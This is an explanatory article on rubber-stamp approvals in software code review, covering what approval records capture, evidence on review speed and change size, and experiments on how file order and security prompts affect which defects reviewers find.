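# Rubber-stamp approvals and review thoroughness in software code review

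## What a code-review approval is and what reviewing is for

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program's source code, usually before it joins the team's shared code. Most software teams require a second person to approve each change, and their software records the approval. Some approvals follow an hour of close reading, while others are rubber stamps, given without any examination that could have changed the decision. Both leave the same record, so it is hard to tell how common rubber stamps are or what harm they do. This uncertainty matters more now that AI coding agents produce changes faster than people can read them.

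### One change, from proposal to merge

Suppose a developer fixes a fault in a payment form on a branch, a separate copy of the shared code, and then opens a pull request, which asks the team to accept the edits. The hosting platform displays the edits as a diff, with deleted and added lines marked. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes what usually happens next. The developer or a simple selection tool names one or more reviewers, the reviewers comment on particular lines, and the developer replies or revises the code. This continues until the reviewers accept the change or somebody closes the request.

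On GitHub, a widely used hosting platform, the reviewer goes through the changed files in a tab. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends taking one file at a time and ticking the "Viewed" box after each. Line comments stay hidden from everyone else until the reviewer submits the review and chooses to comment without a verdict, approve, or request changes. Many reviewers approve with the letters "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and an approval by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, does not count toward the required number.

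Automated tests usually run on the change while people read it. A merge gate is a rule in the platform that blocks the change until set conditions are met. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists conditions such as a minimum number of approvals from people with write access, an approval from the designated owner of the affected code, and passing tests. Once the conditions are met, someone merges the change into the shared code, or the platform does so automatically.

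The requirements for merging code are looser than they sound. A required test counts as passed if the platform skips it. Administrators can bypass the rules unless the team has disabled this. If the author edits the code after approval, the approval lapses only if the team has chosen that setting. Otherwise, it can still cover code the approver never saw.

### What an approval records

According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, a stored review consists mainly of the account that submitted it, its state (such as "approved"), when it was submitted, the revision of the code it applies to, and a text. Reviewers must write something when they comment or request changes, but they may leave the text empty when they approve. GitHub also keeps the diff as it stood at approval, so there is a record of exactly which edits the approver accepted.

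The approval record doesn't show which of those edits the approver read. It has no field for files opened, minutes spent reading, or whether the reviewer ran the code. It gives the time the review was submitted but not the time it started, so the interval between request and approval includes both waiting and reading. The "Viewed" boxes are little help, because a reviewer can tick them without reading the files or read the files without ticking them. GitHub's *Mark files as viewed* (2019) presented the boxes as a way for reviewers to track their own progress, and GitHub's *Pull requests*, a reference for programmers, lists marking a file as viewed and submitting a review as separate operations. The account shows only whose credentials were used to submit the approval, and an AI agent may have been using them.

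Some companies' tools log more than the approval. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) describe how Critique, Google's internal review tool, logs each time a developer opens it, views a diff, comments or approves. They estimated how long people spend reviewing by grouping actions no more than ten minutes apart into sessions. This is much better evidence of reviewing than a bare approval, but it still only measures time with a diff on screen, when the reviewer's attention may have been elsewhere.

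### How inspections gave way to lighter review

Early code review was much more formal. In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described inspection, a procedure for finding defects that consisted of planning, an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework by the author and a follow-up. Participants had fixed roles, including that of moderator. They read the code beforehand, then met to go through it line by line at a prescribed pace.

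Researchers broadly agreed that inspections found defects, but inspections took a great deal of time. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) cites a finding that scheduling alone wasted 20% of a traditional inspection's elapsed time. The inspection meeting may also have added little. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) lists several studies in which the meeting did not improve defect finding and only one in which it did. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby and colleagues, 2014) adds that tight schedules made reviews easy to ignore.

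Contributors to open-source projects could rarely meet, so they reviewed each other's changes by email. Dedicated tools later structured this process, and companies built their own tools. Bacchelli and Bird call the result modern code review and define it as informal, tool-based and regular. It is also usually asynchronous, so each reviewer can read a change when it suits them.

Dropping formal inspection meetings probably removed a safeguard, because the moderator and the other readers could notice when someone had come unprepared. When a reviewer works alone at a screen, colleagues see only the comments and the approval.

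### What reviewers look for and what they find

Bacchelli and Bird studied review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 people who were reviewing changes, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers and testers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the leading motive, and 44% of the programmers put it first. Improving the code in ways that do not bear on correctness, such as readability or consistency, came close behind at 39%, and finding a better solution had 17%. Knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of the code drew between 6% and 9% each. (The shares add up to more than 100%, so some people evidently gave more than one first reason.)

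The comments, however, were more often about code improvements (29%) than defects (14%), which ranked fourth of nine categories. Questions and answers about what a change meant and why the author had made it ranked second. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 were about logic, mostly simple mistakes such as a missed corner case, and five were about security.

Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other aim of review, and that reviewers often lack it. Consistent with this, about 91% of the programmers they surveyed said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. Some interviewees complained that colleagues comment on formatting because it is easy. One senior developer had seen reviewers do so while missing security problems in the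 same code, so a written comment does not prove that the reviewer read the code closely.

Bacchelli and Bird drew their comment sample from threads with at least two comments, so it leaves out reviews in which nobody commented or nobody replied. But two studies that collected their material in other ways also found that defects in the narrow sense are the smaller part of what reviewers find.

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) examined nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software, where one of them observed the meetings, and 23 reviews by students. They called a defect functional if it may cause the system to fail when the code runs. They called it an evolvability defect if it makes the code harder to understand or modify, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. "Maintainability" is the more common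 word for evolvability. Beller and colleagues went beyond review comments and classified more than 1,400 edits that authors made to code under review. The edits came from two open-source projects, ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. The researchers had considered over 30 projects that claimed to review every change and found only two that did.

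| Study | Material | Maintainability | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Company reviews, false alarms excluded | 77% | 23% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Student reviews, false alarms excluded | 85% | 15% |
| Beller and colleagues | ConQAT, random sample | 81% | 19% |
| Beller and colleagues | ConQAT, 100 most recent tasks | 75% | 25% |
| Beller and colleagues | GROMACS | 69% | 31% |

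The agreement is striking given that the projects had different languages, people and procedures. Both research teams counted doubtful cases as functional, so the maintainability share is if anything too low. However, the developers and students whom Mäntylä and Lassenius studied had tested their code before review, which will have removed some functional defects. Maintainability findings also matter. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two functionally equal systems in which adding features to the less maintainable one took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer.

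Review also prompts work that no reviewer requested. Beller and colleagues found that between 10% and 22% of the edits they classified did not come from a review comment. The ConQAT developers explained that code authors had made nearly all of these edits in their project on their own initiative. Such edits occurred only in tasks where a reviewer had also asked for something. In two of the three samples, more than half of the tasks passed review with no edits.

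All these proportions describe what reviewers found and don't measure how much they missed. If a quarter of the findings in a review are functional, the reviewers may have caught nearly all of the functional defects in the change or only a few.

### Review at Google before coding agents

The most complete account of ordinary code review before coding agents is by Sadowski and colleagues, who analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes at Google from January 2014 to July 2016, interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44. One of Google's first employees, who had introduced review there, told them that its main aim was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary.

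The process was light. The median change modified 24 lines, and over a third of changes touched a single file. Fewer than a quarter of all changes had more than one reviewer. The median review took under four hours from start to finish, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in earlier measurements at AMD, Chrome OS and Microsoft. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of resolving comments, and most received no comments beyond the approval.

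The time data make it doubtful that this last figure reflects rubber-stamping on a very large scale. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing and reviewed four changes a week, or roughly 40 minutes a change. This estimate is crude because the two medians come from different periods and the sessions include pauses of up to ten minutes. Still, 40 minutes is a long time for 24 lines, which suggests that many comment-free approvals at Google followed some reading, though it can't establish that any particular one did. Comments also become less frequent for reasons other than careless reviewing. Developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as others, and Sadowski and colleagues suspect that reviewers have fewer questions as familiarity with the code grows.

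All 44 survey respondents agreed that code review at Google was valuable, but only two said the comments on their own recent change had found a bug.

### Thoroughness, effectiveness and the other benefits

Those two answers are compatible because reviewing can succeed or fail in several ways, which the arguments about rubber stamps easily run together. Thoroughness is the effort and attention that a reviewer spends: the time, the lines actually read, the surrounding code consulted. Effectiveness concerns the result, and the usual measure of it is the detection share:

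detection share = defects that the reviewers found ÷ defects present in the change

If a change contains five defects and its reviewers find two, the detection share is 40%. In everyday work, nobody knows the total number of defects, because some of the missed ones turn up later, in testing or in use, and others never do. Researchers who want a firm figure therefore have to use code whose defects they already know, often because they planted them.

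More effort should raise the detection share, but it does not always do so. A reviewer who is new to the code may read for an hour and miss a subtle fault that the file's owner would notice quickly, a difference that Bacchelli and Bird's respondents described. If a change has no defects, the detection share is undefined because its denominator is zero, however carefully the reviewer reads. An empty review is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, and code can still have defects after a long review.

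Review also has benefits that do not depend on finding defects, such as spreading knowledge of the code. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) combines five studies of what people in industry expect from review and lays the groundwork for simulating how far information can spread through it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites a later result that information reaches up to 85% of the participating developers after an average of three reviews. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers at Google had seen clearly more files than they had edited, because they had reviewed the rest.

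A reviewer who approves a change without reading it learns nothing from it and gives up the chance to catch a defect. A rubber-stamped review may still have some benefits. One developer at Microsoft added the whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everybody would know about the change before it was merged. A manager there thought the discipline of explaining one's code to peers mattered even more than the result. Developers who expect a reviewer to read their code may well tidy it before sending it, even if the reviewer never looks.

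## Review speed, diff size and the share of defects found

A rubber stamp is the extreme case of a fast review, so if fast reviews reliably missed more defects than slow ones, a team could judge its approvals by the number of lines in a change and the time the reviewer took. The most common advice on code review, which rests on a similar assumption, is to review a few hundred lines at a time, at a few hundred lines an hour, and to stop after about an hour. The advice to review less code at a time and more slowly is probably right, but the evidence for these particular numbers is weak. The best-known study behind them used a measure that can't distinguish a poor review from a clean change.

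### Measures of speed and success

The usual measure of speed is the review rate:

review rate = lines of changed code examined ÷ hours spent reviewing

A reviewer who spends half an hour on 150 lines has a review rate of 300 lines an hour, so a higher rate means a faster review. Some researchers use the inverse, hours per 1,000 lines, which makes 200 lines an hour 5 hours per 1,000 lines.

The natural measure of success is the detection share, but in everyday work nobody knows its denominator. Many studies therefore count the defects that reviewers found and divide by the amount of code:

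defects found per 1,000 lines = defects found ÷ lines examined × 1,000

This figure is easy to obtain because it ignores the defects that the reviewer missed. The trouble is that it depends on the code as well as on the reviewer:

defects found per 1,000 lines = defects present per 1,000 lines × detection share

Two invented changes show how this can mislead.

| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
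| Lines | 100 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 2 | 10 |
| Defects found | 1 | 5 |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 10 | 5 |
| Detection share | 50% | 50% |

Both reviewers caught half of the defects in the change they reviewed. The per-line figure is lower for the large change only because its code had fewer defects per line. The per-line figures can also match when one review was less thorough. If the large change had contained 40 defects and its reviewer had found 10, the figures would be equal, even though that reviewer had caught only a quarter of the defects and the other had caught half.

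Large changes probably do have fewer defects per line, since many contain little new code. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022), in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, took a random sample of 100 unusually large pull requests from popular GitHub projects and sorted them by purpose. Only 31 were mainly new code. Another 25 moved or renamed existing code, 12 carried existing changes over to another version of the program, and eight updated outside software the project relied on. A 2,000-line renaming, for example, may contain very few defects for a reviewer to find.

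### Fagan's inspection limits

The advice to review slowly is much older than modern code review. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, lists the rules for Fagan's inspections. Four people should inspect the code, each preparing at about 100 lines an hour and never faster than 200. They should then go through it together at about 125 lines an hour, and at most 250, in a meeting of no more than two hours. At 125 lines an hour, a two-hour meeting covers 250 lines, the maximum that Jason Cohen's 2006 book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* gives for Fagan's procedure.

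These limits applied to a procedure that took far more work than a modern review. For 250 lines, each of the four inspectors would prepare for two and a half hours and then meet for two, a total of 18 hours of work. A single reviewer reading the same code at 400 lines an hour finishes in under 40 minutes. Both count as review at a few hundred lines an hour, but they probably don't find the same defects, so results about the speed of inspection meetings may not apply to one person reading a diff.

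### The Cisco study

Most of the numbers that developers quote today come from a study that Smart Bear, a company that sold review software, completed in May 2006. For ten months, 50 Cisco developers working on MeetingPlace, a conferencing product, reviewed every change in Smart Bear's tool, Code Collaborator, before adding it to the shared code. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the company's own summary on AgileConnection, gives the sample as 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Cohen, who founded Smart Bear, told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that it was a study of lightweight review "using our tool". Smart Bear also analysed the data and published the results, and it had a commercial interest in showing that lightweight review works.

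The tool logged the number of lines and the hours people spent, but defects were harder to count. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post by Conley that quotes the study at length, the company did not fully trust the defects that developers had logged. Its analysts instead read the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews and counted as a defect any edit that would not have happened without the review. This definition is broad, and if Cisco's reviewers resembled those in other studies, most of the "defects" concerned readability and structure.

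The sampled reviews found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but 61% of them found none. Reviews of changes under 200 lines found the most defects per line, and the rate fell steeply above that size. Reviewers who read more slowly than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer than average. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit for one review and 400 the maximum, and that reviewers should stay below 300 to 500 lines an hour. AgileConnection adds that above 1,000 lines an hour the reviewer probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all".

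The one-hour limit has a weaker basis. The article derives it by dividing the maximum size of a review, 400 lines, by the maximum speed, 400 lines an hour. This is a mistake, because the result is the shortest time a reviewer should spend on the largest permitted change, not the longest time a reviewer can concentrate. At 200 lines an hour, the same change takes two hours. The advice may still be right, since the article also cites a general belief that concentration falls off after 60 to 90 minutes, and Conley reports that the full study noted a sharp drop after about an hour.

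A deeper problem is that both quantities the study compared depend on the number of lines. Suppose two reviewers each work for an hour and find six defects, one in a change of 200 lines and the other in a change of 600. The first has read 200 lines an hour and found 30 defects per 1,000 lines, while the second has read 600 lines an hour and found 10 per 1,000. On a chart, the faster reviewer looks three times worse, whether that reviewer missed a dozen defects or the second change was simpler and had only six.

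Smart Bear interpreted a low number of defects per line in two opposite ways. When large or fast reviews found few defects per line, it concluded that reviewers had missed some. Reviews in which the author had annotated the change beforehand to explain it, about 15% of the total, also found very few, but there it concluded that authors had found and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes. It considered whether the notes might have lulled reviewers into checking only what the author pointed out. It rejected this after reading 300 of the annotated reviews, because in many of them reviewers argued with the notes or commented on other parts of the code. Conley found it more convincing that the notes had lulled reviewers, and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines. The study didn't report this, and a low number of defects per line is consistent with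 either explanation.

The study also claimed that reviewers find defects at a constant pace of around 15 an hour. It based this on the finding that 94% of reviews, whatever their size, yielded fewer than 20 an hour. This is poor evidence for a constant pace, because the 61% of reviews in which nobody found a defect have a pace of zero and presumably make up most of that 94%.

The advice may still be right. In the Cisco data, quick reviews may have found fewer defects because reviewers missed more, or because the code was easy and had fewer defects to find. Smart Bear had no comparison group and did not adjust for the reviewer's skill or the difficulty of the code.

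### Detection shares in the Personal Software Process

Better evidence comes from the Personal Software Process (PSP), a course for working programmers. Each participant writes about ten small programs and records the time spent on each step and every defect found. From the seventh program on, participants review their own code before they compile it. Because the records include defects found later, in compiling and testing, researchers can estimate the share of defects that the reviews caught.

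Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of Personal Software Process (PSP) data, with 371 and 246 programs. They found that the review rate affected the share of defects removed, even after they allowed for developer ability and other features of the process. At 200 lines an hour or slower, developers caught more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two-thirds in design reviews. The research came from the University of Pittsburgh, not from a company that sells review tools.

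Paulk's doctoral thesis, also at Pittsburgh, had analysed PSP data in more detail a few years earlier. It compared reviews that kept to the limit of 200 lines an hour with faster ones. It made the same comparison for 162 team inspections on a long-running, high-reliability project, where the limit was 250 lines an hour.

| Reviews | Faster than the limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PSP, programs in C (613 reviews) | 42% | 52% |
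| PSP, programs in C++ (330 reviews) | 44% | 53% |
| High-reliability project (162 inspections) | 72% | 61% |

*Average detection shares. The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, and the difference in the third is not.*

In the PSP data, slower reviewers caught a share of defects about ten percentage points higher. When Paulk also accounted for ability, program size and the time spent writing the code, each extra hour of review per 1,000 lines was associated with a gain of two to four percentage points. Slowing from 400 to 200 lines an hour doubles the review time, adding two and a half hours per 1,000 lines, and would raise the share found by about 5 to 10 points, which is a worthwhile gain.

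In the PSP data, Paulk's full model explained only 8% to 10% of the variation in the share of defects found. Some of the remaining variation arises because a small program may contain a single defect, so the share found is either 0% or 100%. The share rose gradually as people reviewed more slowly, with no speed at which performance clearly changed. The limit of 200 lines an hour is therefore a convention, and Paulk suggested setting the limit individually or by a cost-benefit calculation.

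Reviewers who kept to the recommended speed caught just over half of the recorded defects, and those who exceeded it caught about two-fifths. Because reviewers in both groups missed many defects, a missed defect is weak evidence that the reviewer rushed. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) used later data from PSP courses and found a similar rate for design reviews, which caught 53% of the defects that developers had introduced in the design phase.

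These results come from a setting unlike ordinary code review. The participants were checking their own small exercises, so they already understood the code but may have missed defects for the same reasons they introduced them. They also reviewed before compiling, so some of the defects they caught were errors the compiler would have caught minutes later. A colleague who reviews a change today usually sees code that has compiled and passed tests. The remaining defects are likely to be harder to find, and reading speed may have a larger or smaller effect on how many of them a reviewer finds.

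### Whether slowing down is what helps

The advice to review more slowly assumes that the same reviewer would find more defects in the same change by taking longer. None of the studies so far tested this by randomly assigning reviewing speeds. They compared people who chose to review slowly with people who chose to review quickly, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

One obvious difference is skill. A conscientious expert may both read slowly and find many defects, in which case slowing down a less able reviewer would achieve little. Paulk's models partly control for this by using the quality of each person's first three programs as a measure of ability, and the effect of speed remains. That is the main reason to give the PSP evidence more weight than the Cisco study. However, the measure reflects how well people write code, and a good programmer is not necessarily a good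 reviewer. According to Conley, reviewers in the Cisco data sometimes spent very different amounts of time on the same code, and neither the author nor the size of the change explained how fast they read.

Paulk also had data from a small team project in which five programmers built 15 modules. Speed predicted the share of defects found in their individual code reviews but not in their team code inspections. In the inspections, the share depended far more on which programmer was responsible for the module, with averages ranging from 0% for two programmers to 100% for another. Only 13 inspections were usable, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that differences between people could easily hide an effect of speed.

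The difficulty of the code is harder to adjust for. Reviewers slow down when code is intricate, and intricate code probably has more defects, so slow reviews would find more defects per line even if slowing down had no effect. The bias may run the other way when the measure is the share of defects found. Defects in difficult code are harder to spot, so slow reviews would find a smaller share than they would if the code were as easy as the code reviewed quickly, which would hide some of the benefit of going slowly. There is slight evidence of this in Paulk's data, where authors caught a smaller share of their defects in review when a program had taken longer to write relative to its size.

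The same bias might explain the odd result from the high-reliability project, where the fast inspections found a higher share of defects on average. Experienced inspectors may have moved quickly through code they could tell was straightforward. Paulk suggests instead that the project had so many other quality controls that a lapse in one made little difference. The gap could also be due to chance.

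Causation could also run backwards for a simpler reason, which is that finding a defect takes time. The reviewer has to confirm it, describe it and perhaps discuss it with the author. If two people read at the same speed, the one who found five problems would still record a longer review than the one who found none. This would produce a link between slower reviews and more defects found, both at Cisco and in the PSP, and adjusting for ability does not remove it.

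Detection shares are calculated only from the defects that somebody eventually found. If a review catches five defects, testing catches five more, and two are never found, the recorded share is 50% but the true share is 42%. The PSP shares are therefore probably somewhat too high. This affects the comparison between slow and fast reviews only if hidden defects are more common in one group than in the other. The per-line figures from Cisco don't include a total number of defects, so the share those reviewers caught is unknown.

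Experiments on how inspections are structured give another reason to doubt that one variable determines their success. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) re-examined an experiment in which they had changed the size of the inspection team and the number and order of the sessions. These changes did not significantly affect the rate at which inspectors detected defects, although some combinations made the inspections take far longer. Results still varied widely between inspections, and Porter and colleagues concluded that other factors must have been responsible.

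### Elapsed time and reading time

All of this depends on measuring the time spent reviewing. PSP participants recorded that time themselves, and Smart Bear's tool logged it. Most teams know only when the review was requested and when the change was approved.

Suppose a reviewer opens a 100-line change two hours after the request, reads for five minutes and approves it. The recorded rate is about 48 lines an hour, slow enough to meet even Fagan's standard, but the true rate was 1,200. Waiting time always makes a review look slower than it was. If a reviewer approves 1,000 lines two minutes after the request, they can't have read them closely in that time, though they may have seen the code earlier. But a long interval is almost no evidence of how long the reviewer spent reading. Researchers who call a change "hastily reviewed" when its approval came at more than 200 lines an hour will therefore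 overlook hasty reviews that followed a long wait.

There is good evidence that waiting makes up much of the elapsed time in code review. *Debunking the Myths of Code Velocity*, Kudrjavets's summary of a doctoral thesis on code review speed, reports that in more than half of the reviews studied, nothing happened between when a change was accepted and when it was merged. Even with no increase in reading speed, merging changes automatically on acceptance could have sped up projects on the review tool Phabricator by 29% to 63%.

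In *Are We Speeding Up or Slowing Down?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2023) measured the time to first response, acceptance and merging for about 280,000 reviews in four large open-source projects over several years. In FreeBSD, LLVM and Mozilla these times stayed level or fell slightly, although the code grew every year, and Blender showed no trend. One of their explanations is that people review when they get round to it, whatever the state of the code. If this is right, elapsed time reflects habits and schedules more than the effort a change requires. The on-screen time logged by Google and Meta is a much closer measure of reading time.

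### Whether smaller changes do better

One argument for small changes is that reviewers with limited time can read them more slowly. A reviewer with 30 minutes can read 100 lines at 200 lines an hour, but would have to read 1,000 lines at 2,000 an hour. A large change may also be harder to follow even with unlimited time, because the reviewer has to keep more of it in mind.

In Paulk's models of the PSP data, program size had no significant effect on the share of defects found in code review once review speed was included. But the programs were small exercises reviewed by the people who wrote them, so this is weak evidence about how well a stranger would review a 2,000-line pull request. The small team project also showed no effect of size, but only two of its modules exceeded 800 lines.

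Studies of everyday reviews mostly count what reviewers produce, without knowing how many problems the code contained. For example, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that in one of the two open-source projects that Beller and colleagues studied, tasks that altered more code also led to more edits during review. This would happen if reviewers caught the same share of problems in every change. It would also happen if they caught a smaller share in larger changes, as long as that share fell more slowly than the number of problems rose.

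*Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of how file order affects review, examined whether pull requests contained latent bugs, meaning bugs that nobody had yet noticed. This outcome is closer to what teams care about, and the results complicate the rule that smaller is better. Very small pull requests are quick to inspect, but they may not give the reviewer enough context to judge whether the code does the right thing or how it affects other files. The paper warns against a universal ideal size, such as ten files, because the right size depends on the type of change, the reviewer's expertise and whether the edits belong together. It recommends treating size as an early sign that a review may go wrong, whether a change is very large or split into fragments.

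Splitting a change to meet the Cisco size limits helps when each piece makes sense by itself. An author can satisfy a 200-line rule by cutting a 1,000-line change into five pieces, but the reviewers of the pieces may miss a fault caused by how two of them interact.

The limits also affected only a minority of changes, at least before coding agents made large changes more common. In the GitHub data Kudrjavets and colleagues collected for their 2022 study, half of all pull requests had 22 lines or fewer, three-quarters had at most 101, and nine in ten had at most 381. Most changes were well below Smart Bear's lower limit, and only about one in ten came near or exceeded the upper one. Official guidance on size varies widely. The rules for stable versions of the Linux kernel cap a patch at 100 lines, while under Google's guidelines 100 lines is reasonable and 1,000 is usually too large.

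### Whether smaller changes merge faster

According to many guidelines, small changes also get through review sooner, which would give authors a selfish reason to write them. Kudrjavets and colleagues tested this on 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects in ten programming languages. They ranked the pull requests by size and by the time from creation to merge, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, where 0 means no tendency for larger changes to take longer and 1 means identical rankings.

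The result was 0.26, with a range of 0.20 to 0.37 across the ten languages. It hardly varied with the day of the week or with whether a company owned the project. A further 401,790 reviews on the tools Gerrit and Phabricator gave similar figures for the time to merge, from 0.13 to 0.30 in eight projects. Kudrjavets and colleagues could also measure the time to acceptance in these reviews, which leaves out any delay after approval. Those figures ranged from 0.11 to 0.32.

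Kudrjavets and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between the size of a change and its time to merge. This is weak, but a positive correlation appeared in every language and project they examined, so larger changes did tend to take somewhat longer. Their conclusion that size and time to merge are unrelated, and that small changes do not merge faster, is therefore too strong. The data do show that size is a poor predictor of how long any particular change will take. They can't show what would happen if an author split a change in two, since the small and large changes in the sample were different pieces of work. Earlier research was also inconsistent. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the Linux kernel by Jiang, Adams and German, which linked the size of a patch to the time people took to review it but not to the time it took to reach the kernel.

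The weak correlation is easy to explain if most of the elapsed time is spent waiting. If a small change takes 10 minutes to read and a large one takes an hour, but both wait most of a day for attention, the difference in reading time barely affects the total. The median pull request in the sample took about 17 hours to merge. The finding therefore has little bearing on whether small changes receive better reviews.

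### What engineers would give up for speed

Engineers accept much larger changes than the guidelines recommend. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) surveyed 75 developers, 39 of whom worked only on commercial software and 36 at least partly on open source. Their median answer for the largest acceptable change was 800 lines, twice Smart Bear's absolute maximum. Reading 800 lines at 200 lines an hour would take four hours, about six times as long as developers at Google spent on a typical change. It seems unlikely that many respondents had four-hour reviews in mind, so they were probably prepared to read faster than the guidelines allow, skim some of the code, or both.

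The same people were reluctant to trade quality for speed, at least when asked directly. All the open-source developers and 82% of the industry developers were unwilling to compromise on security to merge code sooner. For code quality, the figures were 91% and 69%. More than nine in ten in each group thought code review was valuable and opposed abolishing it. But 56% of the industry developers and 41% of the open-source developers thought engineers should sometimes be able to commit code without review if the project needed it.

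These are opinions from a small group the researchers recruited through social media and contacts in a few projects, and people under pressure to finish may behave differently. Kudrjavets and Rastogi report that, in their own industry experience, senior developers with a long record on a project sometimes ignored the official review process or accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process".

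## Experiments on where reviewers' attention goes

In experiments with planted defects, unlike in the studies of review speed, researchers know how many of the defects each reviewer missed, and they assign volunteers to conditions at random, so one group is unlikely to be more skilled than another. People who reviewed in good faith often missed half or more of the planted defects. Which defects they missed depended on where the defects were and what the reviewers were looking for.

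### The order of the files

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether reviewers find fewer defects in files further down the list. Their 106 volunteers, 72 of them software developers, reviewed a Java change of five files, each about 50 lines long. One file had a corner-case defect, a mistake at the edge of a range: the documentation promised a discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave none to level 2. Another file lacked a "break" statement, so orders to the UK also incurred the surcharge meant for unlisted countries. One group saw the corner-case file first and the missing-break file last, and the other group saw the two swapped. None of the volunteers knew in advance that defects had been planted.

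When the corner-case file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The share who found it fell by about two-fifths. Fregnan and colleagues describe this as 64% lower odds, where the odds are the number of reviewers who found the defect divided by the number who did not (34 ÷ 22 against 18 ÷ 32). For the missing break, the shares were 52% in first place and 43% in last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Does Order Matter?* cites the experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected, which leaves out the second defect.

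Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered more for the corner case because finding it means comparing the code with its documentation, whereas a reviewer can spot a missing break without understanding the program. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Both effects were in the same direction, and the sample was too small to show that they differed in size.

The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which fits the idea that attention declines. Reviewers seem unaware of the effect. When the researchers revealed the defects and asked whether position had influenced the result, about three-quarters of participants said it had not.

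Everyday reviews show signs of the same pattern. Fregnan and colleagues also analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files drew fewer comments, even after they allowed for edit size and whether the file contained tests. The correlation was weak (−0.20), and fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed defects. Many reviewers also do not follow the listed order. In a talk, Bacchelli (2022) reported that reviewers began with the first file in just over half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one listed.

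Putting important files first may only change which problems reviewers miss. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) summarises an earlier experiment in which some developers read the test code before the code it tests. They found more defects in the tests than the other developers did and just as many in the main code, but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the main code.

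Another possible explanation for the position effect is that reviewers run out of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli studied 50 participants and found that those with more working memory were better at finding delocalised defects, which a reader can recognise only by combining code from different places. Working memory was only weakly linked to finding other kinds of defect. They also varied the order in which the parts of a change appeared, and found no substantial evidence that this affected performance or mental load. This doesn't contradict Fregnan's result, because they were testing a theory about keeping related parts together, not about which file comes first. But it does mean the evidence for reordering files is thin.

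### What reviewers are looking for

What reviewers think to look for seems to matter more than file order. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 volunteers a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the change allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. For the other 66, the program accepted a number without checking it, so users could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative one. Both vulnerabilities come from failing to check input, and they have similar remedies.

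Of the reviewers whose code contained the SQL injection, 65% found it, compared with 21% for the unchecked number. Braz and colleagues attribute the gap to SQL injection being better known, since it appears in textbooks and even in a well-known web comic. They then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven found the unchecked number. Sixty people, 41% of the total, never found the vulnerability in their version.

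No comparison group reread the code without a warning, so the second reading alone might explain some of the improvement. But almost half of the participants had missed an ordinary corner-case bug in the same change, and none of them found it on the second reading, so the warning was probably responsible for most of the improvement.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested such prompts with random assignment. Their 150 volunteers reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It could write a user's email address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method long known to be insecure. One group received ordinary instructions, and the other three were asked to look for security problems, two of them with a checklist.

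| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
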